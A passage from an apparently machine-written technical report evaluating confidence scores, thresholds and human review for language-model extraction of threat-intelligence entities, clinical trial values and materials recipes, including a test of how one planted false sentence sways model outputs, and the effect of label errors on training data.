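|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Groups | 17.9 | 4.2 | 36.7 |
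| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 11.8 | 6.3 | 8.4 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | Techniques | 15.3 | 6.6 | −3.4 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Groups | 22.5 | 31.9 | 34.0 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Vulnerabilities | 13.1 | 10.9 | 8.2 |
| GLM-5.3-Flash | Techniques | 15.7 | 7.6 | −6.3 |

Sample agreement was the only score that gained at least 10 points in all six cases, the target Qian had set in advance. On the training reports, however, it missed that target for vulnerabilities with both models. Counting mentions worked best for groups, probably because the main suspect's name recurs in a report. It failed for techniques, whose standard names often don't appear in the text. Once Qian accounted for the number of mentions, DeepSeek's stated confidence was no longer related to correctness, but sample agreement still was.

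A better ranking is not enough to justify accepting items automatically. For vulnerabilities, precision was 0.17 to 0.19 in the highest-ranked part of the list, compared with 0.05 to 0.06 overall. That is still too low to accept those items unchecked, even for a user who requires a precision of only 0.2. Fixed cutoffs also did not work on newer reports, although the ranking still helped there, so a developer has to set the cutoff again for each collection.

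### One misleading sentence

Qian then added one false sentence to each report in 45 cases to test whether the two low-cost models become less confident when the text is wrong. When the sentence attributed a fake vulnerability to the attack, DeepSeek accepted it in 95.6% of cases and GLM in 100%. Qian describes this as one sentence changing 95.6% to 100% of high-confidence judgments, but that range applies to vulnerabilities, and DeepSeek accepted a false organization less often.

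The models' confidence did not help identify the fake item. On average, they returned it in 89% of repeated runs and stated a confidence of 98.0 (DeepSeek) and 85.6 (GLM) out of 100, about the same as for the true item. The models also omitted the true vulnerability when a sentence retracted it, in 34.1% of DeepSeek's outputs and 76.2% of GLM's.

High agreement between runs shows only that the model reads the text the same way each time. A user who wants to know what really happened, not just what the report states, needs a second source even when agreement is 100%.

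### Human review

Human review is a third option besides keeping or dropping an item. If a review costs c_R and always finds the right answer, it is worthwhile when c_R is less than both the expected cost of keeping the item, (1 − p) × c_FP, and that of dropping it, p × c_FN. If a false item costs 5, a miss costs 20 and a review costs 1, the program should drop items whose probability of being correct is below 0.05, accept those above 0.8 and send the rest to a person.

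In a second experiment, Ren and colleagues extracted survival times and response rates from 30 cancer trials. Over three rounds, three models filled in a table and reread the sources to correct it. Each entry then got a confidence label based on how consistent it was across rounds. An entry counted as correct only if the value and both ends of its confidence interval matched the publication exactly.

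| Confidence label | Entries | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| High | 741 | 670 (90%) |
| Medium or low | 63 | 20 (32%) |

Given the costs above, a program should accept the high-confidence group and have a person check the other. That would correct 43 errors and leave 71. Most errors were in the high-confidence group only because it was much larger.

Ren and colleagues therefore also flag high-confidence entries that come from blurred figures or from trials with several conflicting publications. By their count, 50 of the 71 errors were in such entries, and correcting everything flagged would make 783 of 804 entries (97%) right, assuming reviewers make no mistakes. Their accuracy table gives only the number of errors among these extra flagged entries, not how many entries a person would have to read.

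Qian simulated a reviewer who works down the list in order of sample agreement. For vulnerabilities, checking the top 20% covered 96% of the correct items. For groups, 11 of the first 13 items were wrong, so automatically accepting the top of the list and reviewing only the rest would have let in some of the worst errors. Qian recommends that people always check the highest-ranked groups.

Baig, Khattak and colleagues (2026) offer four levels of strictness in *AI-assisted literature mining of perovskite ink formulations*. Their system extracts recipes for the inks used to make perovskite solar cells, first with fixed text patterns and then with Claude Haiku 4.5. The last column below, added for this report, divides the estimated number of correct records by the estimated recall, which should give the number of true recipes in the collection.

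| Records kept | Number | Precision | Recall | Implied true recipes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All from text patterns | 68 | 22% | 67% | 22 |
| Most complete from text patterns | 32 | 50% | 50% | 32 |
| High confidence from Claude | 36 | 65% | 74% | 32 |
| Validated by people | 20 | 100% | 38% | 53 |

The collection can't contain 22, 32 and 53 true recipes at once, so the four rows are not points on one curve. The first two rows also imply about 15 and 16 correct records. If so, the stricter setting lost no correct records, and recall should not have fallen. The 100% is true by definition because people had removed the wrong records.

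Baig and colleagues call the figures indicative because they rest on only 20 validated records. For the ink's concentration, for example, 5 of 14 extracted values were correct, a precision of 36% (95% confidence interval 16% to 61%). A user whose threshold is 0.5 could not tell from this sample whether to accept the values. For the perovskite's formula, all 18 extracted values had the right elements, so one system may need different thresholds for different fields.

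### Graph edges

In a knowledge graph, one false entity can create several false relations. If a report links one group to three vulnerabilities, extracting a second group by mistake could add three false relations. Qian compared the extracted relations with a gold graph and measured F1 scores of 0.05 to 0.33. For GPT-6.1-Sol on vulnerabilities, precision was 0.057 for the items and 0.049 for their relations, and recall was 0.899 for the items and 0.750 for the relations.

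Missing the true group would also lose three edges, but a graph built from many documents can often recover them. If five independent reports state the same fact and the extractor has a 60% chance of finding it in each, it has a 99% chance of finding it at least once. Other documents seldom contradict a false edge, so they rarely help remove it. This is a reason to set a high threshold when the sources overlap and a lower one for facts that appear only once.

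### Training data

Extracted lists can also serve as labels for training another extractor. *The Effects of Hallucinations in Synthetic Training Data for Relation Extraction*, by Rogulsky, Popovic and Färber, gives the clearest measurement of how much errors in such labels harm the trained extractor. It studies training texts that a language model writes from a list of facts. The model may add facts that are not in the list, which the paper calls hallucinations. The text states these added facts but the labels omit them, so the study measures the effect of missed items, not false ones.

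One experiment compared two versions of the same extractor, one trained on DocRED and the other on the more complete Re-DocRED, by testing both on Re-DocRED. A second experiment deleted one label from each text that had at least two, which removed 28.1% of all labels. In a third, Llama 2 added facts of kinds the extractor was not supposed to find.

| Training data | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|
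| Re-DocRED, more complete labels | 89.9% | 68.8% |
| DocRED, many labels missing | 94.9% | 29.6% |
| Short texts, complete labels | 93.1% | 93.0% |
| Short texts, 28.1% of labels deleted | 91.4% | 73.9% |
| Short texts, irrelevant facts added | 92.6% | 91.0% |

Missing labels cut recall by 39.2 percentage points in the first experiment and 19.1 in the second, because the extractor learned to omit correct items, as in Sun's training experiment. The second result is more reliable because only the deletions differed. Adding irrelevant facts lowered recall by 2 points.

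A strict threshold is therefore risky when the output will become training labels, because every correct item it removes is a missing label. But the experiments included no labels unsupported by the text, so they can't show how much a lenient threshold would hurt.

Another option for training data is to discard a whole text when its labels are in doubt. Rogulsky and colleagues joined each text's labels into one sentence and had an entailment model judge whether that sentence implied everything in the text. If it didn't, they treated the text as containing an unlabeled fact. On a test set in which half the texts were clean, the check passed 94% of the clean ones, and 90% of the texts it passed were clean.
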